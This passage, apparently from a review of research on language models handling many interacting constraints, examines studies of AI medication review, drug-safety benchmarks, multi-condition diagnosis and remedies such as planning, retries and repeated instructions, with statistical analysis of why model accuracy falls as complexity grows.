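Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on real records from the National Health Service (NHS) in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. From a database of more than two million adults, they selected 300 patients, then excluded 23 because of data problems. They deliberately included many complicated cases. A third of the 300 patients had records that matched a prescribing warning, and another third were similar patients whose records did not.

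For each patient, the model read a chronological record of diagnoses, medicines, test results and other events. It then listed any medication problems and recommended what to do about them. An experienced clinician judged whether each problem was real, whether the model had missed any, and whether the recommendation was right.

| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Clinician found a problem | 206 |
| Model flagged at least one problem | 206 of 206 |
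| Model also identified every problem correctly | 121 of 206 |
| Model also recommended the right action | 71 of 206 |
| Clinician found no problem | 71 |
| Model flagged none | 59 of 71 |

The model was fully correct for 130 of all 277 patients, or 46.9%. Among only the patients who needed a change, the rate was 34%. The model would have scored 95.7% if it had been judged only on identifying whether each patient had a problem.

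When the model made mistakes, it had usually found at least part of the problem. For each of the 206 patients with a problem, it listed at least one real problem. Its lists were incomplete or partly wrong for 85 patients. For 57 of them, it mixed real problems with false ones, and for the other 28, it listed only real problems but missed at least one.

### Why the recommendations failed

Normand and colleagues identified 178 failures and sorted them by cause. Only 25 involved wrong facts about medicines or guidelines.

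| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence given the available information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without consulting the specialist who manages it |
| Applying a guideline without adapting it to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding how the health service works | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate, when no single tablet provides the intended dose |
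| Wrong facts | 25 | Believing that a heart medicine, Monomil XL, contained clopidogrel |
| Choosing a sensible goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive pill before arranging a replacement |

The model's prompt covered some of these situations. It included the rules that doctors often prescribe two strengths of a medicine to reach the right dose, and that very frail patients do not necessarily need preventive medicines, but the model did not always apply them. The prompt was long and contained many other rules. Normand and colleagues did not test a shorter version, so the study cannot show whether the number of instructions contributed to these errors.

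Other instructions may have made the model too decisive. It had to propose a specific action that would resolve the problem, and it could not give vague advice or a referral that did not state what should happen. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have caused some of the overconfidence. The model also could not ask questions or look anything up, and the records lacked doctors' full notes.

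The clinician judged that 48% of the failures would cause no harm if someone followed the recommendation without further review, and 44% would cause only mild harm. One failure could have caused severe harm. The model recommended that a 76-year-old woman with heart failure stop verapamil immediately. Verapamil is normally unsuitable in heart failure, but she probably took it to control atrial fibrillation, so a doctor needed to find out why she was taking it before changing it. The prompt's example of a good recommendation, which concerned a different interaction, began "Stop verapamil immediately", and this may have influenced the answer.

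### Does the number of medicines matter?

Normand and colleagues also gave each review a score from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.83 for patients on four or fewer medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more. We would expect this pattern if more medicines made a review harder, but the study cannot isolate the effect of the number of medicines.

Patients who take many medicines also tend to be older and to have more diseases. The score had a correlation of −0.28 with both the number of medicines and the number of long-term conditions on record, and −0.25 with age. When a regression included all three, none had a statistically significant effect of its own, although the number of medicines came close (*p* = 0.055). Together they explained only 10% of the variation in scores. The three measures rise together so closely that 277 patients are too few to separate their effects, so the number of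 medicines may still matter.

The scoring method could also produce some of the decline. For patients with a problem, the score is:

score = ½ × (*F*₁ for the problems + score for the recommendation)

*F*₁ combines precision, the share of listed problems that are real, with recall, which normally means the share of real problems that the model found. But the clinician recorded only whether the model had missed anything. If it found some problems and missed others, its recall counted as 0.5. Finding nine of ten problems therefore gave the same recall as finding one of two, and *F*₁ would be 0.67 in both cases if the model listed no false problems.

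The model has more chances to miss a problem when a patient has more of them, so the number of problems alone can lower the score. For a patient with no problems, the model scores 1 if it recommends no intervention. Patients on few medicines seem more likely to have no problems, which would also raise their average score.

A controlled test would start with one patient who has a known medication problem. Researchers would add medicines that do not affect the problem and check whether the model still finds it. They would then add medicines that interact with it and compare the results. None of the studies in this section does this, and a brief literature search found no others.

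The nearest result comes from a simpler task, listing the medicines a patient currently takes. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested how many of these medicines open models included. Mistral-7B included 96% for patients taking one medicine but only 24% for patients taking 11. Llama 3.1 8B fell to about 80% for patients taking ten or more, while Llama 3.3 70B remained nearly perfect up to 16. The total length of the medication history made no difference, so the number of medicines to list seems to have caused the omissions. However, the comparison is between different patients, who may also differ in other ways.

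Even a few omissions could undermine a review. A model that lists only eight of a patient's ten medicines can check only 28 of the 45 pairs. After listing the medicines, a model must still judge them correctly, and Llama 3.3 70B's results show only that a model can keep track of many medicines.

### How far to trust one clinician's grades

The clinician graded each patient while looking at the model's answer. This saves time, but it can cause *anchoring*, a tendency to accept a judgement that someone has already proposed.

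To estimate the effect, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient. On repeated runs, it again flagged 96.4% of the patients it had originally flagged, but again cleared only 62.9% of those it had originally cleared. They calculated that a model this variable should agree with the clinician on whether a patient had a problem in 87.8% of cases. It actually agreed in 95.7%, and they attribute the difference to anchoring. At the same rates, a new run would miss about seven of the 206 patients with a problem, so the perfect detection rate probably overstates what a clinic could expect.

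An automated scorer that used the clinician's judgements as its reference gave the model's repeated runs an average of 0.46. Its formula was stricter in some respects, so this result is not directly comparable with the clinician-based scores of 0.65 to 0.83. With high reasoning effort the model scored slightly lower, at 0.44, mainly because it raised more false alarms. Smaller models did worse, including MedGemma, a Google model adapted for medicine, which scored 0.24.

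A second reviewer might also have found different problems. In the *Medication in older patients reviewed multiple ways (MORE) study* at a Dutch hospital, an outpatient pharmacist and a decision-support program each raised concerns in an average of 1.8 out of seven categories, such as dosage or duplicate medicines, while geriatricians raised concerns in 0.9. The difference shows how much a reference answer can depend on who writes it, though more concerns do not necessarily make a better review.

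### When a warning no longer applies

The NHS model often identified a risk without identifying that it did not matter for the particular patient. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Its benchmark, MedPIC-Bench, has 467 questions based on published medication-safety recommendations. Of these, 284 present a fixed case. Most of the other 183 come in pairs that differ in one fact about the patient, which changes whether a rule applies.

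One rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL per minute. In one question, a 73-year-old man has a clearance of 52, so the rule does not apply. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, correctly wrote that none of the listed painkillers needed a lower dose. It then returned to the general caution about tramadol and weak kidneys, and answered tramadol.

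Across 28 models, average accuracy was 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the paired cases. Every model did worse on the paired cases. Average accuracy was 57.7% when the change made a rule apply and 37.1% when it stopped one from applying.

| Model | Fixed cases | Paired questions | Both questions in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 38.2% |
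| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.3% | 56.8% | 32.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| Average of 28 models | 63.6% | 45.1% | 20.0% |

The models often gave a familiar warning to patients it did not fit, and 85.6% of the responses with this mistake mentioned the fact that should have ruled the warning out. The models answered each question separately, without seeing the other version, so the lower score does not mean that they were sticking to an earlier answer.

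The answer format may explain some of the difficulty, because the right answer can be "None of the above" when a rule does not apply. Normand and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bedi and colleagues changed medical exam questions to make this the correct answer. In one example, accuracy fell from 85% to 60%. MedPIC-Bench could separate the effect of the format from that of the rule if it included more questions in which the rule no longer applies but another medicine is still the right choice.

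On average, the models answered both questions in a pair correctly 20.0% of the time. This low figure mostly reflects the difficulty of the individual questions, since about 21.5% of pairs would be fully correct if each model answered the two questions independently at its own average accuracy. It does not prove that the models ignored the changed fact, although a model that always ignored it would never get both questions right.

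Medical training raised the score on the paired questions from 33.3% for Gemma 3 27B, a general model, to 51.4% for MedGemma-27B, from the same family. But MedGemma-27B got only 32.4% right when a rule no longer applied. Models did best on questions about pregnancy, at 84.5%, where a single fact often leads to a well-known warning. They scored 39.1% on interactions between medicines and 37.7% when the answer depended on several clinical facts together.

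Unlike most models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, was slightly better at withdrawing a warning (77.9%) than at giving one (74.6%). Hou and colleagues suggest that it explicitly tied each judgement to the rule's conditions.

These errors occur on questions about a single rule. For a patient on ten medicines, a model may have to check dozens of rules, most of which do not apply. A model that gives familiar warnings too readily could therefore raise many false alarms, even if it never misses a real risk.

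### Choosing several medicines together

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the related task of deciding which medicines to prescribe, using 1,547 multiple-choice questions built from the records of 584 hospital patients in the United States. Each question includes the patient's history and what has happened in hospital so far. The options are the medicines that doctors ordered at that moment and about five unsuitable ones, each with a dose and a route such as oral or intravenous.

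A model gets an exact match only if it chooses all the right medicines and no others. GPT-5 had the highest exact-match rate, at 48.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 47.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46.1%. These models score about 90% or more on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with one correct answer each.

The exact-match rate fell sharply as the number of correct medicines rose.

| Model | One correct medicine | Seven or more |
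|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.7% | 20.0% |

Longer answers give a model more chances to make a mistake, but this does not fully explain GPT-5's decline. A question with one correct medicine usually has six options, and a question with seven correct medicines usually has twelve. If GPT-5 judged each option independently and equally well, its exact-match rate would fall from 69.2% to 48%. Even with 18 correct medicines, the most in any question, it would be about 24%. Gemini 3 Flash declines less than the same calculation predicts, which is a fall to 13% with seven correct medicines.

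This may be because the two models err in different ways. GPT-5 misses more of the correct medicines than Gemini 3 Flash does, but most of the medicines it chooses are correct. Gemini 3 Flash chooses more wrong ones. A cautious model like GPT-5 will do well when one option is correct but badly when seven are, so its steep decline is weak evidence that interactions between the medicines caused the additional errors.

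The number of correct medicines also differs from the number a patient takes, because it counts the orders at one moment. A long list may include routine orders that are hard to predict from the patient's condition. A physician checked a sample of 95 unsuitable options and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate. This supports the choice of wrong answers, but it doesn't show that every medicine the hospital doctors ordered was necessary. A model could miss an exact match by leaving out a medicine that another doctor would also have omitted.

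Some errors were much clearer. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded allergy to heparin, a closely related drug. Gemini 3.1 Pro prescribed concentrated sugar solution to a patient whose blood sugar was already high. Avoiding these mistakes required no subtle judgement, because the relevant facts were in the patients' records.

Chen and colleagues examined 137 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash chose a medicine on the patient's own allergy list. When they repeated the list at the end of the prompt, the models avoided those medicines in 117 cases (85%). The models could therefore use the allergy information, but had failed to do so when it was in a long record. Repeating earlier instructions also helped models follow them in the MMMT-IF conversations. Repetition would not be enough for the patient with low blood pressure, because the difficulty there was weighing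 several known facts against one another.

### Comparisons with pharmacists

None of these tests of language models had pharmacists complete the same task. In the NHS study, one clinician fully accepted 46.9% of the model's reviews, but the study did not measure how often that clinician would have accepted a pharmacist's. A human reviewer might make some of the same errors as the model.

The comparisons that exist favour using a model alongside a person. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a crossover study from September 2026, describes models as still lacking pharmacists' expertise. It also cites an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which a model and a human reviewer together found significantly more medication errors than either did alone. The model must therefore have helped find errors the human would have missed, even if it was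 not the better reviewer overall.

Normand and colleagues describe a larger trial of this kind of assistance in ordinary care, in which Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had access to a safety check based on GPT-4o, and they made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Differences in how patients later reported feeling were small and not statistically significant. The trial covered primary care in general, so it does not show how much the system would help with a patient on 15 medicines.

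Older software can match pharmacists on narrower measures. In the MORE study, the decision-support program flagged concerns in as many categories as the pharmacist did, and it flagged more concerns about duplicate medicines, doses and interactions than the geriatricians did. The study counted concerns but did not establish how many should have led to a change in treatment. It is therefore unclear whether the program reviewed medicines better or only gave more warnings, like the hospital alerts that prescribers override.

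## Diagnosing several conditions at once

A medication review usually starts from existing diagnoses, but making those diagnoses can also involve interacting conditions. Two diseases can cause the same symptom, and a patient with both may first report a complaint that points to only one. Tests of diagnosis often avoid this difficulty. For example, *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026) tests psychiatric diagnosis on 712 real records but leaves out patients with more than one disorder "to ensure label clarity".

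*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, September 2026) instead deliberately varies the number of conditions, using a benchmark of 1,600 synthetic patients with one to four conditions each.

### How the cases are built

Half the patients come from ePOCT+, a set of decision rules for diagnosing and treating sick children. The other half come from *DDXPlus* (2022), a dataset of about 1.3 million synthetic patients covering 49 conditions. Each source supplies 200 patients for each number of conditions, *k*. Software builds a patient in four steps:

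1. It draws *k* conditions, favouring common ones and pairs that tend to occur together. For ePOCT+, these tendencies come from 36,779 real records. For DDXPlus, a language model estimated which pairs go together.
2. It merges the findings for all the conditions into one record, listing any shared finding once.
3. It rejects the case if two conditions cannot coexist or affect different age groups, if their findings contradict each other, or if a condition has no finding of its own. It then draws a new set of the same size.
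4. It adds one or two unrelated complaints, regardless of *k*.

Suppose the software draws influenza and an ear infection. The record might list fever once, along with a cough, muscle pain, ear pain and an unrelated sore knee. The model has to pick both conditions from a list of candidates without being told how many the patient has.

In the full-record setting, the model sees every finding at once. In the interview setting, it sees only the patient's age, sex and opening complaint, and can ask up to 20 questions. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, plays the patient and answers from the record.

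*Exact-set recovery* is the share of patients for whom the model names every condition and no others. It is stricter than an all-pass rate because an answer also fails if it includes an extra diagnosis. In the example, "influenza" fails, and so does "influenza, ear infection and bronchitis". The Jaccard index is more forgiving. It divides the number of correct diagnoses by the number of different conditions that appear in the answer, the true set or both. The two answers score 1/2 and 2/3.

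### Results by number of conditions

| Source, model and setting | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, Gemini-3.8-Flash, full record | 76% | 23% | 4% | under 1% |
| DDXPlus, Gemini-3.8-Flash, interview | 22% | 8% | 1% | under 1% |
| DDXPlus, GPT-5.6, full record | 30% | 10% | 4% | under 1% |
| DDXPlus, GPT-5.6, interview | 27% | 6% | under 1% | 0% |
| ePOCT+, Gemini-3.8-Flash, full record | 34% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
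| ePOCT+, GPT-5.6, full record | 39% | 24% | 12% | 10% |

None of the six models recovered more than 10% of sets in interviews, averaged over all four values of *k*. Interviewing lowered scores even for patients with one condition. On average across models, it did not make the Jaccard score fall faster as conditions were added.

The records usually contain enough information to identify the whole set. Kesmen and colleagues trained a simple logistic regression for each condition on about 80,000 other cases from the same DDXPlus generator. From the full record, these regressions together recovered 99.5% of sets with one condition, 91% with two, 79.5% with three and 79% with four. The best language model for each set size recovered 76.5%, 23%, 8.5% and 2.5%.

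The program had an advantage because it had learned how this software produces patients. Its results show what the records contain, but not how well a doctor would do. If conditions did not affect one another, a program that recovers 99.5% of single conditions should recover 98% of sets of four. This program recovered fewer, so merging the findings makes the cases harder.

### Comparison with the independence baseline

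Under the independence baseline, a model's success rate for two conditions should be the square of its rate for one. On DDXPlus records, Gemini-3.8-Flash would then fall from 76% to 58%, but it fell to 23%. GPT-5.6 would fall from 30% to 9%, and it fell to 10%. The conditions may have interfered with one another for Gemini, while for GPT-5.6 the chances of error may have accumulated without interference.

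But the square is the wrong baseline here, because it also squares the chance of adding no wrong diagnosis. A patient with two conditions gets one answer, not two. If *r* is the chance of naming each true condition and *q* is the chance of adding no wrong one, and all of these are independent:

exact-set recovery = *r*ᵏ × *q*

GPT-5.6's low score with one condition came mostly from a low *q*. Its average *F*₁ was 0.65, and an answer that names the right condition and a wrong one has an *F*₁ of at most 0.67. To average 0.65, GPT-5.6 must have given the right condition plus at least one wrong one in over half of the cases, so it named the right condition more than 80% of the time. If *r* and *q* had stayed the same with two conditions, it would have recovered at least 24% of the sets. It recovered only 10%, so the closeness of that result to 0.30 squared is a coincidence.

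When a patient had a single condition, Gemini rarely added a wrong diagnosis to a correct one. With four conditions, its average Jaccard score was 0.28, close to the 0.25 a model would get for naming one correct condition and nothing else. Its scores may therefore have fallen steeply largely because it tended to name few diagnoses. A model that always named one diagnosis could score 76% on single conditions and would score zero on pairs, even if the second disease did not make the first harder to recognise.

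In the ePOCT+ results, the square of a model's rate on one condition is also a poor guide to its rate on two. With the full record, all six models did better on two conditions than the square, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improved from 14% on one condition to 21% on two.

Recall, the share of true conditions that a model names, is better evidence because extra wrong diagnoses do not lower it. Across the six models, average recall on the full DDXPlus records fell from 89% with one condition to 55% with four. If recall had stayed at 89%, the models would have found about 3.5 of the four conditions on average, but they found 2.2. The drop seems to come from the number of conditions, although the conditions in the larger sets may also have been harder on average.

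### Gathering evidence and interpreting it

A model can miss a condition because it never asks about the relevant symptoms or because it misreads the answers. To separate these causes, Kesmen and colleagues took 168 patients with one of seven respiratory conditions and matched each with a patient who had the same condition, the same opening complaint and a second condition. GPT-5.6 chose up to 20 questions from a list of 49. A decision tree fitted to data from other patients chose from the same list, always picking the question that reduced uncertainty the most.

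GPT-5.6 and a statistical program then made diagnoses from the same sets of answers. The table shows exact-set recovery.

| Evidence | GPT-5.6, one condition | GPT-5.6, two | Program, one condition | Program, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to GPT-5.6's questions | 32.7% | 13.7% | 73.8% | 45.8% |
| Answers to the tree's questions | 47.0% | 23.2% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| Answers to the whole menu | 42.3% | 26.2% | 85.7% | 78.6% |

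For patients with two conditions, giving GPT-5.6 every answer on the menu raised its score from about 14% to 26%. Giving the program the evidence GPT-5.6 had originally gathered raised the score to 46%. GPT-5.6 therefore lost more by misinterpreting evidence than by failing to gather it. It also used all 20 questions in nearly every interview, while the tree needed an average of 7.5 for these patients and collected more useful evidence. Both the tree and the program had learned from more than 10,000 patients generated in the same way, which probably exaggerates their advantage.

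The matched patients also provide a cleaner test of the load effect. With the whole menu answered, GPT-5.6 named a given condition in 85.7% of patients who had it alone and in 77.4% of those who also had another. The program's rate fell too, from 96.4% to 92.9%, so some of the difficulty comes from the merged findings. GPT-5.6's drop was larger than the program's, but the difference was statistically reliable only when GPT-5.6 read the answers to the tree's questions, not when it read the whole menu.

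### Anchoring on the opening complaint

A model can anchor on a patient's opening complaint. Kesmen and colleagues tested for this with 195 patients who each had two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 interviewed each patient twice. One interview opened with three findings from one condition, and the second opened with three findings from the other. GPT-5.6 named the condition that the opening findings came from 65% of the time and the other condition 32% of the time. For Gemma-4, a smaller open model, the rates were 58% and 41%.

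Part of this gap arose because the model received three findings for one condition before it asked anything. In the main interviews, which open with a single complaint, the gap between equally severe conditions was smaller but grew as the interview went on. For four open models, it widened from 8 percentage points at the start to 16 when the model stopped, though the 16-point figure is uncertain. The models seem to have chosen questions that favoured the opening condition.

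If naming one condition kept models from naming the other, they would name both much less often than the separate rates predict. GPT-5.6 named one condition in 65% of interviews and the other in 32%, so independence would predict both in 21%. It named both in 17%. For Gemma-4, the predicted and actual rates were both 24%. These results show little sign of a direct trade-off between the two diagnoses, but differences in difficulty between patients could hide some competition, because they would tend to raise the rate of naming both.

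*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) reports similar behaviour in 32 models, including several strong reasoning models. The models worked through 20 blood-cancer cases in three stages and had to request each test result. Of the diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete at the first stage, 66% were still wrong or incomplete at the last. But the last stage also required a more specific diagnosis, so anchoring does not explain all of these failures. Some models recovered well, including Claude Opus 4.5, which corrected all six of its early errors.

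### The true number of conditions and further questions

In interviews with 50 patients for each *k*, Kesmen and colleagues tested whether it helped to tell a model how many conditions to look for. It helped with single conditions but had mixed effects with two or more, and exact-set recovery still fell sharply as *k* rose. The new prompt also replaced the instruction to keep investigating after finding one likely disease, which may have cancelled some of the benefit.

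For patients with four conditions, the six models usually got at least one condition wrong even when they named the right number. On full DDXPlus records, they named the right number for 41% of patients with one condition and 14% of those with four. Among those answers, every condition was correct 84% of the time for patients with one condition and only 7% of the time for those with four.

Asking more questions did not solve the problem either. GPT-5.6 typically stopped after seven. The researchers made it continue to 20 and, after every answer, used a separate call to the model to list the conditions that the evidence supported so far. After 20 questions, these lists contained an average of 1.4 correct conditions for patients with three conditions and 1.9 for patients with four. The lists kept growing past the point where the model would have stopped, but most of the additions were wrong,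 so the Jaccard score did not rise.

One likely reason is that additional questions help only if they concern a condition the model has missed, and otherwise produce more findings that fit many diseases. In a check on later questions, the share of true conditions that had appeared on at least one list rose by 6.6 percentage points after the natural stop, compared with 6.1 points for wrong conditions that closely matched the patient's findings. The extra questions therefore barely helped the models tell true conditions from plausible alternatives.

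Braitsch and colleagues found that models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. This correlation is across models, so it does not show that making a given model request more information would improve its diagnosis. A better model may both request more tests and interpret them better.

### A formal model of tracking one hypothesis

Kesmen and colleagues describe the pattern by comparing two idealised doctors. A *set tracker* judges every condition separately, so it recognises influenza equally often whether or not the patient also has an ear infection. A *single-hypothesis tracker* divides 100% of its belief among the candidate conditions. It takes the condition with the largest share as its working diagnosis and asks only about findings linked to that condition. At the end, it names every condition whose share reaches a threshold.

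A single-hypothesis tracker splits 100% of its belief among the conditions. If influenza has 95% and new evidence raises the ear infection to 40%, influenza can keep at most 60%, although the patient may well have both. If the threshold for naming a condition is 30%, the tracker can never name more than three.

Once the working diagnosis seems secure, the tracker also has little reason to keep searching. If ε is the share of belief outside the working diagnosis and *L* is the number of candidates, the information it expects from any one question is limited:

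expected information ≤ *h*(ε) + ε × log₂(*L* − 1)

Here *h*(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. With 49 candidates, the limit is 0.57 bits when the working diagnosis is assigned a probability of 95% and 0.14 bits when it is assigned 99%.

The models tested resemble this tracker but do not match it exactly. Their falling recall is evidence against the set tracker. But unlike a strict single-hypothesis tracker, they gave longer answers when patients had more conditions and named pairs about as often as independence predicts. Kesmen and colleagues state that the formal model does not describe how a language model computes its answer.

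Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, found a possible mechanism. They gave Llama 3 models tasks with several correct labels, such as naming the emotions in a tweet. A model usually gave nearly all the probability to the label it was writing and almost none to the others, even those it named later. This would fit a model that considers one diagnosis at a time, but the experiments did not involve diagnosis.

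### Synthetic patients and real ones

In real patients, one disease can hide or alter the signs of another, and treatment can change both. CLIMB's merging rules leave out most of these effects. Clinicians checked which conditions could occur together but did not review every generated case, and no doctors took the test for comparison.

The models also ran with reasoning switched off or at the lowest available setting. The researchers cite evidence that reasoning does not prevent losses in long conversations, but that evidence has little bearing on the full-record setting, which has no conversation. Reasoning made a large difference in logic puzzles, so these scores may underestimate what these models can do with more reasoning. Most of the six are smaller, cheaper models, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.6.

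*Dr. Assistant* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from 242 real patient profiles, again with a language model playing the patient. GPT-5's recall, with partial credit for related diagnoses, fell from 0.53 for patients with one diagnosis to 0.43 with two, 0.40 with three and 0.38 with four. GPT-5 listed fewer than two diagnoses on average, so short lists could account for much of the decline. A smaller model that Guo and colleagues trained for medical interviews gave slightly longer lists, and its recall was about the same with four diagnoses (0.55) as with one (0.54).

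A different scoring rule can make the measured failure rate very low. Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, counted only missed diagnoses, and only for conditions that could clearly be inferred from the patient's data. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both older than any model in CLIMB, missed 0.5% of those conditions.

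## What raises the limit

A remedy can make the model more likely to satisfy each constraint, or it can reduce the interference between constraints. The table uses invented rates to show the largest number of constraints that at least half of all answers would satisfy together. In the second row, each pair of constraints conflicts slightly, which multiplies the chance of success by 0.98.

| | Each constraint passes 90% of the time | Each constraint passes 95% of the time |
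|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 6 | 13 |
| Slight clash in every pair | 4 | 6 |

Halving the failure rate roughly doubles the limit if the constraints don't interact, but adds only two constraints if they clash slightly. At a 90% pass rate, removing the clashes would also add two.

Each of the main remedies suits a different failure, and some can lose track of interactions.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Input | Check | Interactions it can lose |
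|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Stopping early or losing count | The whole request, with more tokens | The model's own | None by design |
| Splitting the task | Too much to handle in one step | One part and its constraints | Each part separately | Constraints that span several parts |
| Repeating the instructions | Overlooking earlier text | The whole request, with the constraints again at the end | None | None |
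| Program checks | Unnoticed violations | A finished draft | Every constraint that has a program | Clashes with constraints that have no program |
| Solver or database | Errors in search or recall | Facts and rules in a formal language | Agreement with the formal version | Any exception left out of that version |

### Planning, self-correction and retries

Vasileva tried three remedies in the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, each on three models, and measured the threshold, which is the smallest number of constraints at which the all-pass rate falls below half.

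In the planning trial, the prompt told Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to write a plan before answering. Control runs had the same token budget but no such instruction. Planning did not shift the threshold in a consistent direction, and GPT-5.5's fell from eight to seven. The fitted per-constraint pass rates were almost the same:

without a plan: 93.0% × 0.948ᵏ⁻¹

with a plan: 90.2% × 0.952ᵏ⁻¹

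With eight constraints, both formulas give 64%. Two of the models wrote a plan every time and the third did 56% of the time, so the models were not simply ignoring the instruction. Asking for a plan may add little when a model already reasons before it answers.

In the self-correction trial, a second prompt gave the same three models their own answers to check and revise. The all-pass rate did not change for Claude Opus 4.7. It rose by 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5, whose threshold moved from seven to eight, and by 11.5 points for DeepSeek. Vasileva attributes the gains to the second pass fixing borderline answers, which helps most when a model is unreliable. But DeepSeek often left out the markers around its final answer, and a second pass gave it another chance to include them. The comparison is approximate because some second attempts failed to run.

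In the retry trial, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick answered each prompt five times, and a prompt counted as passed if any answer met every constraint. The all-pass rate increased by up to 22 to 24 points, and Claude Opus 4.6's threshold rose from three to five. To get this benefit, a user needs a way to recognise the successful answer, such as the program that scored this test.

### Why five attempts gained so little

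If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

Vasileva calculated that independent attempts would have raised the all-pass rate by up to 51 to 54 points. The models gained about two-fifths of that.

Suppose a model passes a third of 100 prompts on its first attempt. If it had a one-in-three chance of passing each prompt, five attempts would raise its pass rate to 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 86.8%, a gain of 53.5 points.

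Suppose instead that the model always passes 20 of the 100 prompts, never passes another 40, and has a one-in-three chance per attempt on each of the remaining 40. Its first attempt still passes about 33 prompts. After five attempts, it has passed the 20 easy prompts and about 35 of the uncertain ones, or 54.7% in total. The gain is 21.4 points, compared with 53.5 if every prompt had a one-in-three chance, because extra attempts help only on the 40 uncertain prompts.

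The real results fit this pattern. A model's five answers to a prompt nearly always differed, yet the models tended to fail the same prompts each time. Retries therefore help with occasional slips but not with a combination of constraints that a model consistently gets wrong. Such a combination may contain constraints that clash, or a single one that the model can rarely meet.

### More tokens and longer reasoning

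The larger token budget in the planning trial's control runs raised DeepSeek's threshold from three to five but made little difference to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's threshold was seven in the main test and eight in the control runs, a difference that could be chance. A larger budget helps a model that would otherwise run out of tokens, but it helps less once the model can finish its reasoning.

Longer reasoning has mixed effects. Xu and colleagues report that it raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate in ComplexIF from 22.3% to 37.6%. In the NHS medication study, however, high reasoning effort slightly lowered the score.

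Reasoning can also improve the content of a model's answers while making them less likely to meet their constraints. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, tested the very small model Qwen3-0.6B on 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three constraints checked by a program. With reasoning turned on, the share of correct solutions rose from 13.8% to 25.0%, but the share of answers that met every constraint fell from 31.2% to 25.2%. The share that did both hardly changed, from 5.7% to 6.2%. Some of the fall in compliance may come from unfinished answers, because a response that never ended its reasoning failed every check.

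Careful reasoning can fail even on a single constraint. Vasileva describes a request for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted sentences, counted the words and corrected several mistakes, but its final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9. Llama 3.1 405B passed without such reasoning by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end. Claude interpreted the rule correctly but miscounted, and a simple program could have caught the error.

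### Splitting a task into parts

Splitting a task works best when each part needs only a small, definite result from the others. Short commands in SCAN and single moves in Tower of Hanoi are parts of this kind, and splitting greatly improved results on both tasks.

The manager's notice about the water shut-off is harder to split. Suppose a model writes each of the six sentences separately, given only the required first letter and the ten-word minimum. If each sentence had 13 words, it would pass its checks, but the notice would have 78 words, three over the limit. The notice could also leave out the word "Thursday" and any mention of the lobby, because no particular sentence has to include them.

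The manager could fix this by dividing the shared constraints among the sentences in advance, allowing each sentence at most 12 words and requiring "Thursday" in the first and the lobby in the fourth. Any six sentences that met these rules would fit within 75 words. The new rules let the writer meet most of the interacting constraints separately, but they also rule out some good notices. Someone also has to notice the interactions before dividing the constraints.

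Divide-Verify-Refine splits a request into separate constraints, checks a draft with programs and has the model revise it. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on two small models with lists of five or more constraints, and both did worse with it. In the published results, an average of 11.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers met all the program-checked constraints without the method, and 7.0% did with it. For Qwen2.5 7B, the averages were 10.6% without it and 6.5% with it. A revision made to meet one constraint can break another, but the results do not show whether this caused the drop.

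### Repeating the instructions

Repeating a constraint helps when the model can meet it but has overlooked it, as in the MMMT-IF conversations and the prescriptions written despite a recorded allergy. Kutomanov reports that in Mittal's experiments with format rules and a second task, repeating the rules at the end of the prompt often restored joint compliance to 90–100%.

Repeating constraints does not make them more compatible with the task or with one another. In one of Mittal's tests, adding a format rule reduced a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93% to 27%, and repeating the rule would not necessarily recover the lost accuracy. Repetition also helps little when a model already retains its instructions, as models seemed to in ComplexIF.

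### Programs, solvers and databases

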